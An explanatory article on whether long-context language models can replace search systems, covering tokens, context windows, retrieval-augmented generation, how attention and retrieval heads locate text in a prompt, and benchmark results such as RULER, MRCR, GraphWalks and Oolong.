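# Does a longer context window turn a language model into a search system? In-context lookup, retrieval and citation

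## What a context window is and what a search system does

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, at each step choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. The user supplies a prompt, which can be a one-line question or a question accompanied by documents, and the model continues it with an answer. In 2022 those documents could be a few pages at most. By late 2026 the leading models accept a thousand pages or more at once. A user can paste in a large collection of contracts and ask which has the longest notice period, a job previously done with search software. The people who build such tools disagree about whether the search software is still necessary.

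### Tokens and the window

Models process text as tokens, which can be single characters such as z or whole words such as cat. Software called a tokenizer splits longer words into several tokens. According to Google's developer page *Understand and count tokens*, a Gemini token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The usual rule of thumb is three quarters of a word per token.

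Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens now hold roughly 555,000 words, compared with about 750,000 on earlier models. Two models with the same advertised capacity can therefore differ by about a quarter in how much English text they can hold.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. In a conversation, earlier questions, earlier answers and attached files all count towards the total. What happens at the limit depends on the software around the model. Some chat applications drop the oldest messages, and others have a model summarize them. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, when a program calls the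 company's newer models directly and the answer reaches the limit, the model stops there.

A user may also get less than the model's full window. AI Toolbox (2026), a vendor of browser extensions for chatbots, lists 32,000 tokens for free users of the Gemini app and about a million for users on Google's higher plans.

### What is in the weights and what is in the prompt

A model can draw on information from two places, its weights and its prompt. The weights are numbers set during training, and they hold general knowledge such as grammar, the capital of Peru and how a lease is usually worded. Anthropic compares the context window to working memory and distinguishes it from the large body of text used in training.

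A language model's weights reflect training data only up to a cutoff date. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, so the model can use a contract signed that October only if the contract is in the prompt. Pasting it in does not change the weights, so a new conversation starts without it.

An experiment at Google shows how much the prompt can add. Kalamang is a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, and a model cannot translate into it from its weights alone. Researchers put a 500-page reference grammar, a dictionary and about 400 pairs of translated sentences in the prompt of a Gemini model. Google's *Long context* reports that the model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

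In-context lookup means finding information in the prompt rather than recalling it from training. The model does this through attention, an operation that lets each step draw on earlier tokens in proportion to how relevant they are to that step. An answer from the prompt can look exactly like one recalled from training. This is a problem for a user who wants to search, because only the answer from the prompt is based on a specific document.

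### How a search system works

A search system starts from a collection, which might be the web, a library catalogue or a firm's 10,000 files. Each item has an address, such as a web link, a shelf mark or a file path.

Before any query arrives, a search system reads the whole collection and builds an index. The classic kind works like the index at the back of a book, listing the documents that contain each word, often with the word's positions. When a query such as "adoption leave" arrives, the system fetches the lists for the two words and combines them. Because it doesn't have to read the documents again, a search over millions of them can take a fraction of a second.

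Usually too many documents match, so the system ranks them. BM25, a long-established ranking formula, scores each document by adding up a contribution from each query word. The contribution grows with how often the word occurs in the document, though each further occurrence adds less, and it shrinks if the document is longer than average. It also depends on how rare the word is. In the simplest version, the rarity weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000, a word that appears in 10 documents gets a weight of about 6.9, and one that appears in 5,000 gets about 0.7. So "adoption" counts for far more than "leave" if few files mention adoption and half mention some kind of leave.

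The system returns a list of addresses, usually with a title and a line or two of text. The user opens the documents and judges what they mean; the system does not interpret them. If no document contains the word, the list is empty.

Keyword matching works poorly when people use different words for the same thing. In *Is RAG Dead?* (2026), the programmer who blogs as AkitaOnRails gives the example of a customer who types "my wifi's down" when the manual refers to loss of connectivity at the physical layer. A keyword index will not match that query to the manual's wording.

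### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, puts a search system in front of a language model. The software searches a collection first and places only the best-matching passages in the prompt. The common version runs like this:

1. Split. A program cuts every document into chunks, typically of 400 to 1,000 tokens, by the figures of chenzheruc, a blogger who wrote about the method in November 2025. Neighbouring chunks often overlap a little, so that a sentence on the boundary has a better chance of surviving whole.
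2. Embed. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, such that passages with similar meaning get vectors that point in similar directions. A vector database stores the vectors along with the text.
3. Retrieve the top k. The same embedding model converts the question into a vector. The database compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way), and returns the k closest chunks. Early systems often set k to 5.
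4. Place in the prompt. The software pastes the chunks above or below the question, with an instruction to answer from them.
5. Answer. The model writes its reply with those chunks in view.

Many builders also run a keyword search beside the vector search and merge the two rankings. Many then have another model, a reranker, reorder the candidates by how well each fits the question, which chenzheruc estimates adds 0.3 to 2 seconds per query.

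The method spread because it let a model with a small context window answer questions about a collection of any size. Five chunks of 600 tokens come to 3,000 tokens, which fitted the models of 2022 and left about a thousand for the question and the answer. But the model receives only the chunks that the retrieval step picked, so if the chunk with the answer ranks sixth, the model never gets it. AkitaOnRails describes two ways this happens. The cut between chunks can go through the middle of a table, or a question about "authentication errors" can bring back every chunk on authentication except the useful one, whose writer used the word "login" instead.

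In full-context prompting, the user or the software puts the whole collection in the prompt along with the question, with no splitting, embedding or retrieval. This became a serious alternative only once context windows had grown.

### How the windows grew

OpenAI's 2022 model GPT-3.5 had a window of 4,096 tokens, as Alderson recalls in *Why Claude's new 1M context length is a big deal*. When the makers of NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about one's own documents, began work in the summer of 2022, they could fit about 1,500 words in the window. By November 2024 they could fit up to 1.5 million (quoted in Willison, 2024).

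Most of that growth came in one jump. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took 128,000 tokens as standard and one million for a limited group of testers. Its predecessor had taken 32,000. *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) gives the new model's limits and reports that the team had run 10 million tokens in its research. Google (2024) loaded more than 700,000 words into the million-token version at once. The same model later took two million tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Long context*.

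Other companies took a while to follow. Anthropic offered a million tokens on Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and, according to Willison's notes, made that size generally available on two models on 13 March 2026. *The million token models*, in the newsletter AI Central, says the race to one million tokens ended in early 2026 and argues that how well a model uses its window now matters more than how large it is. At the end of 2026, a million tokens is the usual size. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists it for all four current Claude models, including the cheapest. GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 family have it too.

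A few models have much longer windows. On 2 December 2026 the company Subquadratic released a model with a four-million-token window, described in its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reports that the start-up Refiant launched Protea, which has a 10-million-token window, in July 2026. Fern 0.1 has a window of the same size. In August 2024 Willison (2024) quoted the company Magic on a model it had trained for 100 million tokens of context, or about 750 novels. These numbers are limits on how much text a model will accept, and they do not measure how well it finds information in that text.

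A million tokens is about 1,500 A4 pages, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Google equates it to eight novels of average length or 50,000 lines of code, while Alderson counts four or five novels. The novel counts differ because novels vary in length. At Google's figure of four characters per token, a million tokens is roughly four megabytes of plain text.

### The disagreement among builders

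TWIML AI's June 2026 podcast episode *Is RAG Dead?* raises the question: if a model can take in whole libraries, "why bother with retrieval at all?"

Some builders think models with long context windows don't need retrieval. chenzheruc regards RAG as a stopgap for models with short windows and declares a "post-retrieval age". Subquadratic markets its four-million-token model by promising that customers can work with entire document collections and skip the pipeline, arguing that any step that selects or summarises may discard something the model needs. Google takes a milder position, recommending that users supply all the relevant information upfront but acknowledging that retrieval is still valuable in specific scenarios.

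On the other side, the podcast's guest was Alex Bowcut, head of engineering at Sphere, which automates tax compliance. Sphere's system keeps retrieval because even a correct answer needs the right legal citation and has to withstand expert review.

People disagree about RAG partly because "RAG is dead" can mean either that nobody needs to search before asking a model or only that a cruder search will now do. Evidence for the second claim doesn't support the first. AkitaOnRails, for example, is often scathing about RAG, but his own recipe begins with a keyword search that returns 100 to 300 hits, then loads the matching files whole and leaves the fine selection to the model. This removes chunks, embeddings and the vector database, but it is still retrieval. He would also keep the older machinery in some cases, including collections of hundreds of gigabytes, users whose vocabulary differs widely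 from the documents', and audits in which someone must prove which document the system consulted.

### Five requirements

A fairer comparison starts with what people rely on a search system to do. Five requirements cover most of this, and the following sections examine whether a long prompt meets each one.

A search system has to cover the collection. A document can't turn up in the results if it is missing from the index or, for a language model, didn't fit in the prompt. A staff handbook fits easily in a window of a million tokens, but the 500 gigabytes of raw text that AkitaOnRails mentions as too much for his method would come to about 125 billion tokens, enough to fill 125,000 such windows.

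A search system has to find what is relevant. The standard measure is recall, the share of the relevant items that a system finds. If eight contracts in a collection contain an indemnity clause and the system finds six of them, recall is 75 percent. A system could reach 100 percent recall by returning everything, so evaluators also measure precision, the share of the returned items that are relevant. To answer many real questions, a system must find all eight contracts, which is harder than finding any one of them.

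A search system has to report when the documents do not contain the answer. A keyword search does this by returning an empty list. A vector search always returns the closest chunks, however distant, unless the builder sets a cut-off. A language model produces text whatever the prompt contains, so it has to write that the answer is missing and not substitute a plausible one from its weights.

A search system has to show where each claim came from. An ordinary search result links to its source, so the user can reach it in one click. A language model's answer is new text. To offer the same check, the answer needs grounding, meaning that it rests on identifiable text that was supplied or retrieved, and citations that lead the reader to the right passage.

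Finally, a search system has to do all this efficiently and on current text. It processes the documents once, when it builds the index, and each query after that takes little computation. But the index goes out of date as the documents change. In an example from AkitaOnRails, a firm with 10,000 documents, 200 of which change every day, has to re-embed the changed ones in a daily job, and until the job finishes the system searches yesterday's text. A prompt built from the current files avoids this lag, but the model has to process every page for every question unless the provider has stored the processed form from an earlier request, and that stored copy can also go out of date.

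## How a model finds a passage in its own prompt

A search engine finds a document by comparing a query with an index built beforehand. A language model does something similar every time it produces a token, using the form of attention described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017). That paper introduced the transformer, the design used in most current language models.

### Queries, keys and values

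A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer multiplies every token's vector by learned weights to produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The query represents the information to look for at the current step, the key represents what a token can be matched on, and the value holds the information that moves forward if the match is good.

Suppose a lease contains the sentence "The notice period is ninety days" and a user asks how long the notice period is. The model has written "The notice period is" and must now produce the number. A layer does this in four steps.

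1. Compare. It takes the dot product of the current query with the key of every earlier token, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means a good match.
2. Scale. It divides each score by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. Without this step, longer keys would produce larger scores simply because the sum has more terms.
3. Convert to weights. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that every weight is positive and all of them add up to 1.
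4. Blend. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

In symbols, with the queries, keys and values stacked into the tables Q, K and V, the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If the token "ninety" receives a weight of 0.95, the output consists almost entirely of its value, and "ninety" becomes the most likely next word. By the middle layers, the vector for "ninety" contains information from the surrounding words, so its key can reflect that this number is a notice period. A question about "how far ahead I must tell the landlord" can therefore match this token without shared wording, but a keyword index would probably miss it.

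Each layer runs in parallel several copies of this operation, called heads, each with its own weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer because a single head averages everything it attends to into one result.

A model computes the keys and values of the prompt once, when it first processes the text, and keeps them in memory while it writes the answer. This store, called the KV cache, is the nearest thing a model has to an index, because the model builds it before writing the answer and then consults it for each word.

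### How attention thins out

Because the weights always add up to 1, every extra token in the prompt takes a share of the total. Suppose the right token scores 10 higher than the others, which all score the same. Since e to the power of 10 is about 22,026, the right token counts for as much as 22,026 of the others. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens its weight is 22,026 / (22,026 + 999), or about 0.96. At 10,000 tokens the weight is 0.69, at 100,000 it is 0.18, and at a million it is 0.02, so the output is almost entirely a blend of irrelevant text. This effect is called attention dilution.

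To restore the weight of 0.96 at a million tokens, the gap has to grow from 10 at a thousand tokens to about 16.9. The increase is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that in any ordinary transformer with a finite vocabulary, a head's scores stay within a fixed range, so the weight on each token must eventually shrink in proportion to one over the number of tokens. The wider the range, the longer the prompt in which a head can still pick out one token. They fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's small open models and recorded the spread between the highest and lowest score in each head. The average was just under 6 in both, but the widest spread was 14.8 in Gemma 2B and 32.7 in Gemma 7B. By the arithmetic above, a head with a spread of 5.7 can give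 one token out of 4,000 at most 7 percent of its attention, while a head with a spread of 32.7 could easily pick out one token in a million.

The worked example also assumes that all the wrong tokens score equally badly, but in real text some score close to the right one. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, proved that the sharpening a head needs depends on how many wrong tokens score near the top. Earlier analyses gave answers ranging from the square root of the logarithm of the length to the logarithm squared, and each was right for a different pattern of wrong-token scores.

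### Why real models do better than the example

The example has a single head with a fixed lead. A Llama 2 model with seven billion weights has 1,024 heads, and a lookup can succeed if a few of them are sharp. Later layers can also repeat the lookup with a query that earlier layers have refined. The size of the lead is learned, and training on long texts favors weights that make it larger.

Designers can also build the sharpening into the model. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, so that the highest score's lead grows with the number of competing tokens. *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives each head its own factor, arguing that some heads need sharp focus at long range and others don't.

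In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 0.6 billion weights, to answer a question by writing the four-digit code of the right document from a collection in its prompt. The training prompts held 256 documents. The test prompts held from 500 to 10,000, the largest about a million tokens long. Accuracy fell from 95.8 percent to 0.2 percent.

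The researchers then examined the layer where the model settles on its answer. With 500 documents, the right one accounted for 0.91 of that layer's attention output. Its share fell to 0.19 with 2,500 documents and 0.01 with 10,000. The total output shrank by only about a third, so the later layers received a signal of roughly the usual strength that came almost entirely from wrong documents. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in the layer ranked the right document first for 33 percent of the questions, but the model wrote the right code for only 19 percent.

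Two changes recovered part of the loss. Sharpening the scores as the collection grew, or having a middle layer shortlist 256 documents for the later ones, raised accuracy with 10,000 documents to between 16 and 19 percent. An ordinary vector search built from the same base model did only slightly better, falling from 95.5 percent with 500 documents to 20.2 percent with 10,000. The collection was full of lookalikes chosen to be hard, and these reduce the accuracy of vector search too. Dilution explains the rest of the model's fall, from about 20 percent to nearly zero. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model and a predecessor of the current Gemini 4 family, also fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent, with no special training for the task.

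### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified the attention heads that look up text in the prompt. They used needle tests, which hide a known fact in long filler text and ask the model for it. As the model wrote out the hidden sentence, a head counted as copying a token if its highest attention weight fell on that same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score was the share of the sentence it copied, averaged over about 600 tests with prompts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues called any head with a score of at least 0.1 a retrieval head. Only 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified in the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen 1.5 and Mistral families.

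A high score shows that a head is active during copying, but not that the copying depends on it. To test whether it does, Wu and colleagues disabled the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of the total, and every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered the scores far less.

One sentence hidden in the prompt said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some retrieval heads turned off, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them off, it recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent and plausible answer that came from its weights instead of the prompt. Its performance hardly dropped on questions it could answer directly from general knowledge.

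Models already have these heads before developers extend their context windows. Wu and colleagues compared Llama 2, which has a window of 4,000 tokens, with a version that accepts 80,000 and found that both use largely the same heads. A longer window thus lets a model apply an existing ability to more text.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that in newer Qwen and Gemma models, disabling retrieval heads still did more harm than disabling other heads in the same layers, so depth could not explain the difference. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) kept the number of weights fixed and divided them among fewer, wider heads. A model of three billion weights scored 51 on RULER, a suite of long-prompt tests, with 8 heads of 512 entries in each full-attention layer, and 36 with 32 heads of 128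 entries. They trained each design only once at that size, but the results from three runs of a smaller model were similar. Widening the queries and keys helped more than widening the values, which suggests that choosing the right position is harder than carrying its content forward.

### Position

The output of the attention formula stays the same if two tokens swap places and keep their keys and values. Transformers therefore need a separate signal for position, and most open models now use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product, only the difference between the two angles matters, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are.

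Each pair turns at its own speed, like the hands of a clock. In a typical configuration, with 128 entries per key and a setting called the base at 500,000, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest takes about 2.6 million. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens but soon repeat, so only the slow ones can distinguish a token 100 places back from one 100,000 places back.

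Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tested whether RoPE interferes with retrieval heads. The experiments used four open models of seven to eight billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2) and prompts of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, with a random passphrase hidden in text from old books. Between 4 and 9 percent of the heads in each model qualified as retrieval heads. Switching off all 87 in OLMo-2 cut accuracy from 100 percent to zero, and switching off all 58 in Qwen2.5 cut it to 58 percent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not change accuracy in either model.

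A larger base slows the rotation, and developers raise it to extend a model's window. Bayram found no sign that this suppresses retrieval heads, since the three models with a high base had more of them than Llama 2, which has a low base. But retrieval did depend on the slowest-turning entries. When he zeroed the 32 slowest of the 128 entries in each of OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads, accuracy on 4,096-token prompts fell to 18 percent, compared with 98 percent when he zeroed 32 entries at random. Removing the slow entries also hurt recall in the other four models he tried it on.

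These results have two limitations. Most of the experiments that switched off attention heads used prompts of 4,096 tokens or fewer, a tiny fraction of current context windows. Which heads are identified as retrieval heads also depends on the detection method. In Qwen2.5, two methods agreed on only 22 percent of the heads, although both led to the same conclusions.

### What cheaper attention gives up

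Full attention compares each new token with the key of every earlier token, and it keeps every key and value exactly as computed. A phone number that appears once on page 3 of a thousand-page prompt is therefore still in the cache at the end, although dilution can stop the model from picking it out. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe full attention's recall as nearly lossless in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. This recall takes a lot of computation, because the work for each new token grows with the length of the prompt.

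Some designs need less computation or memory because they store less of the prompt or attend to less of it. Sliding-window attention covers only the most recent tokens. Recurrent designs such as Mamba 2 compress the text into a fixed-size summary that they update as they read. Tandon and colleagues propose test-time training, which keeps training the model on the prompt as it reads, compressing the text into some of its weights.

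They built each design with three billion weights, used a window of about 8,000 tokens in the designs that had one, and ran the same needle tests on all of them. The table shows the percentage of hidden passkeys each model recovered. The last row, calculated by division, shows the share of the prompt that fits inside the window.

| Design | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
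| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| One full layer for every five windowed | 100% | 93% | 88% | 69% | 21% |
| Sliding window only | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Mamba 2 with sliding window | 99% | 49% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Test-time training with sliding window | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| Share of prompt inside the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

The last four rows are almost identical. Mamba 2 and test-time training found the passkey about as often as it was in the last 8,000 tokens, which suggests that their compressed memories kept almost nothing of passkeys that came earlier. On a harder test with a long random identifier, full attention recovered 64 percent at 128,000 tokens, while the compressed designs recovered 3 or 4 percent. Full attention also recovered 64 percent at 8,000 tokens, so its errors had little to do with length.

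Test-time training predicted the next word of a book better than full attention did at every length, and it processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast. Compression keeps what helps to continue a text, such as plot, style and subject, but drops seemingly irrelevant details that a search often depends on.

Sparse attention can avoid this loss if it chooses positions by content rather than recency. Subquadratic's four-million-token model does this, and can reach any position in the prompt while attending to only some of them. It scores 92.6 percent on RULER at that length. Selection also leaves fewer tokens competing for weight, which is how the 256-document shortlist helped in the experiment by Gollapudi and colleagues. But as in retrieval-augmented generation, the selection step may miss the right passage.

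Reducing the computation that attention requires does not by itself fix dilution. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats computation and dilution as separate problems because different mechanisms address them, and describes linear attention as a way to reduce computation.

### Attention compared with a search index

A search index and a transformer's cache are both prepared from the text in advance. The entries in a search index are independent of one another, so deleting a document means removing only its own entries. In a transformer, each token's key and value depend on everything before it, so removing a passage from the cache means recomputing everything after it, as Wang and Liu (2026) point out in *Memory as a Cache*. They built a model that encodes each block of text separately, so that blocks can be added or removed without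 affecting the rest. The cache also takes up far more memory, because it holds keys and values for every token in every layer, while a vector database needs one vector per chunk. Gollapudi and colleagues put the difference at about a thousandfold.

Unlike a search engine, which receives one query from the user, a model computes a new query in every head for every token it writes, and each query can draw on what the model has already found. If the notice clause reads "as defined in Schedule 4", the model can then look up Schedule 4 within the same answer, whereas an ordinary index would need a second search.

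Attention and vector search match text in nearly the same way. The attention score and cosine similarity, which ranks chunks in vector search, are both dot products and differ only in the divisor.

Attention and search engines differ most in what they return. A search engine sorts the matches and returns the best ones as separate items, while attention adds the matches together. If eight contracts in the prompt contain an indemnity clause and a head matches all eight equally well, its output is one vector with an eighth of each. The model then has to separate the clauses as it writes, with a new lookup for each.

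Standard attention also cannot return an empty result, because its weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the prompt fits. When a model invented an answer in the needle tests by Wu and colleagues, its retrieval heads had mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which carries little meaning. Wang and Liu's model includes an empty slot that a head can attend to when nothing matches, but the model must still turn that result into a statement that the documents hold no answer.

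Finally, the value vectors that attention retrieves have no file name or page number attached. To name a source, a model has to write the name as text, usually by copying a label from the prompt. Gollapudi and colleagues placed each document's code before and after its text so that their model could copy it, but the model still wrote wrong codes even when one of its attention heads had ranked the right document first.

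In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues extract that internal ranking by adding up the attention scores of selected heads and using the totals to retrieve passages. This requires software with access to the model's internal scores. A chatbot user sees only the generated text, in which page numbers are predicted like everything else and can be wrong.

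## How recall over long prompts is tested, and the scores so far

A chatbot user cannot see which passages a model attended to, so the practical way to judge how well it searches a prompt is to ask questions with known answers. Since 2023, researchers have built many benchmarks that put a long text in the prompt and compare the model's reply with a stored answer. The tasks range from finding one out-of-place sentence to counting things across the whole text.

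### One needle

The programmer Greg Kamradt made the needle test popular in 2023. He hid a sentence in a long run of essays and varied both the length of the text and the depth of the sentence. The sentence about a sandwich in Dolores Park, which Wu and colleagues used to locate retrieval heads, comes from his test. The question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?", and a reply passes if it matches the hidden sentence.

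Current models nearly always pass tests of recall over long prompts. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) reports near-perfect scores at 1, 2, 6 and 12 million tokens for a model the company trained mostly on texts of 1 million tokens.

The test is easy because the needle is unrelated to the text around it, so no other passage is a close match. The question also tends to share words with the needle, so an ordinary keyword search would pass most versions of the original test. Chroma, which makes a vector database, argues that the test therefore mostly checks literal word matching, and its own study varied the wording of the needle and the surrounding text.

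### RULER

Nvidia researchers released RULER in 2024 to make the test harder without complicating the scoring. A program can generate its 13 tasks at any length. Some add competing needles. Others scatter a chain of assignments through the text (X1 is 12345, X2 equals X1, and so on), and the model must list every variable whose value is 12345. In other tasks, the model must find the most frequent words in a long list or answer questions about encyclopedia passages.

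*HELM Long Context*, a comparison of long-prompt abilities by Mai and Attia published at Stanford, gives an example of the fourth kind. The model must give the address of the pub whose landlord is Mick Carter. According to document 170, Carter, a character in the soap opera EastEnders, runs the Queen Victoria. Document 252 gives the pub's address as 46 Albert Square, Walford. More than a thousand other passages, on subjects such as an American beer company, are padding. A reply counts as correct if it contains the reference address.

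GPT-4.1, the strongest model in that 2025 comparison, got 70 percent of these two-step questions right in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and 88 percent of the questions that needed only one passage.

RULER also measures a newer model's effective context length, which can be shorter than its advertised window. This is the longest prompt at which the model still beats the score of the small model Llama 2 7B on 4,000-token prompts. That baseline is 85.6 percent, according to danjcleary in *Do long context windows actually work?* Roberts, in *Needle Threading*, tested 17 leading models on a different set of retrieval tasks and also found that many had an effective limit well below the supported one.

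Subquadratic's Savant scored 92.6 percent at 4 million tokens, averaged over the 13 tasks. That average could hide a poor score on one task. If the tasks count equally, a model that was perfect on 12 and scored zero on the thirteenth would average 92.3 percent. Scores can differ widely even between similar tasks, as they did for GPT-4.1, whose scores on one-passage and two-step questions were 18 points apart.

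### Eight near-identical needles

Multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR, removes the main weakness of the needle test by making the needles look like the filler. Google researchers introduced it in 2024 in their report on Gemini 1.5 and in the paper *Michelangelo*. OpenAI later published its own version.

The prompt is a long synthetic conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, such as a formal letter about erasers or a riddle about cars. In the eight-needle version, the user makes the same request eight times and gets eight different texts. The prompt ends with an instruction. In the example Mai and Attia reprint, the model must put the string dejbsyVpvK in front of the sixth riddle about cars and write nothing else.

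If the string is missing, the reply scores zero. Otherwise a program compares the reply with the correct riddle character by character. The score is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of both texts. If the riddle and the reply each have 400 characters and 300 of them match, the score is 600/800, or 75 percent. A model that picked one of the eight riddles at random would average 12.5 percent from correct picks, plus some credit for characters that the wrong riddles share with the correct one.

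MRCR tests something attention does badly, because an attention head blends equally good matches together. The sixth riddle also contains nothing that marks it as the sixth, so the model has to keep the first five separate to count them.

Scores used to be very low. The best model in the HELM comparison scored 25.6 percent on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Mai and Attia describe the task as computationally simple. The next table shows the eight-needle scores of four successive OpenAI models on prompts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens.

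| Model | MRCR v2, eight needles, 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so the score rose by 60 points in six months. On prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, OpenAI reports 91.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra, so a better model could not outscore GPT-6 Astra at that length.

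Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among Anthropic's models. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports a score of 76 percent at 1 million tokens, and aigazine reports 78.3 percent, up from about 18.5 percent for earlier versions.

### GraphWalks and the argument over MRCR

GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, fills the prompt with a list of one-way links between nodes that have meaningless names. Suppose a3f links to 9c1 and 77e, and 9c1 links to d05. One type of question asks for a node's parents, meaning every node that links to it. The only parent of d05 is 9c1. The other type asks for a breadth-first search, which starts at one node and finds every node a given number of steps away. The only node two steps from a3f is d05.

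A model can answer the parents question in one pass through the list, collecting each matching link. The search takes several passes because the link for the second step may come earlier in the prompt than the link for the first.

The score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). If the right answer has ten nodes and the model lists eight, and six of those are correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. The following scores come from Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's safety and capabilities.

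| Task and prompt length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256K | 99.96 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1M | 97.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first search, 256K | 91.1 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first search, 1M | 79.4 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5, but Claude Fable 5, on general release, has the same weights with added safeguards.

Claude's MRCR score fell sharply between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The long-context section of the Mythos 5 card reports only GraphWalks. The two leading companies so emphasize different tests, and it matters which one better measures the ability to search real documents.

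*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) makes a reasonable case against MRCR. It calls the questions unrealistic, since people seldom ask for the second poem on a topic, and describes MRCR as a measure of basic counting ability. A model might find all eight riddles, miscount, and score almost nothing. High MRCR scores also don't always carry over to other long tasks. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR but fell well behind the older GPT-5 on the test introduced in *Oolong*.

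But dropping MRCR also removes a useful measurement. Real collections are full of near-duplicates, such as successive drafts of a contract or twelve monthly reports on one template, and a user who wants the clause from the third draft needs a model that can tell the drafts apart, which is the ability MRCR isolates. GraphWalks doesn't test this, because a node's name either matches exactly or doesn't. It is also no more realistic, since no one pastes in half a million tokens of random names. And if a company stops reporting a test after its score has fallen, customers can't use that test to see whether the ability has recovered. Publishing both scores would take little extra work.

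### Counting across the whole text

In all the tests above except some RULER tasks, most of the prompt is irrelevant to the question, so a search engine could in principle discard that part. Bertsch and colleagues wanted questions whose answers depend on nearly every line.

The Oolong benchmark has two halves. The synthetic half uses ten collections of short texts that people had already sorted into categories, such as text messages marked as spam or not, and app reviews marked as positive or negative. Each item was given a date and a user number, its category was removed, and the items were packed into prompts of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Items in the spam collection average 57 tokens, so a 128,000-token prompt holds about 2,100 messages.

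The model then has to answer questions such as which category is most common, how many messages from certain users belong to it, or whether it became more common after a given date. Each item is easy to classify. For example, "Crash when set a demodulation! :(" is plainly a negative review. The task is hard because the model has to judge every item and keep accurate totals.

Most answers must match exactly, but numerical answers earn partial credit equal to 0.75 raised to the power of the error. A count that is off by one scores 75 percent, one off by five about 24 percent, and one off by ten about 6 percent.

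The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Bertsch and colleagues took the correct answers from fans' hand counts of the dice rolls and spells in each episode. To check that models could not answer from memory, they asked 100 questions without the transcripts, and the best single run got six right.

| Model | Synthetic, 8K | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | Transcripts, 175K |
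|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 25.4 |

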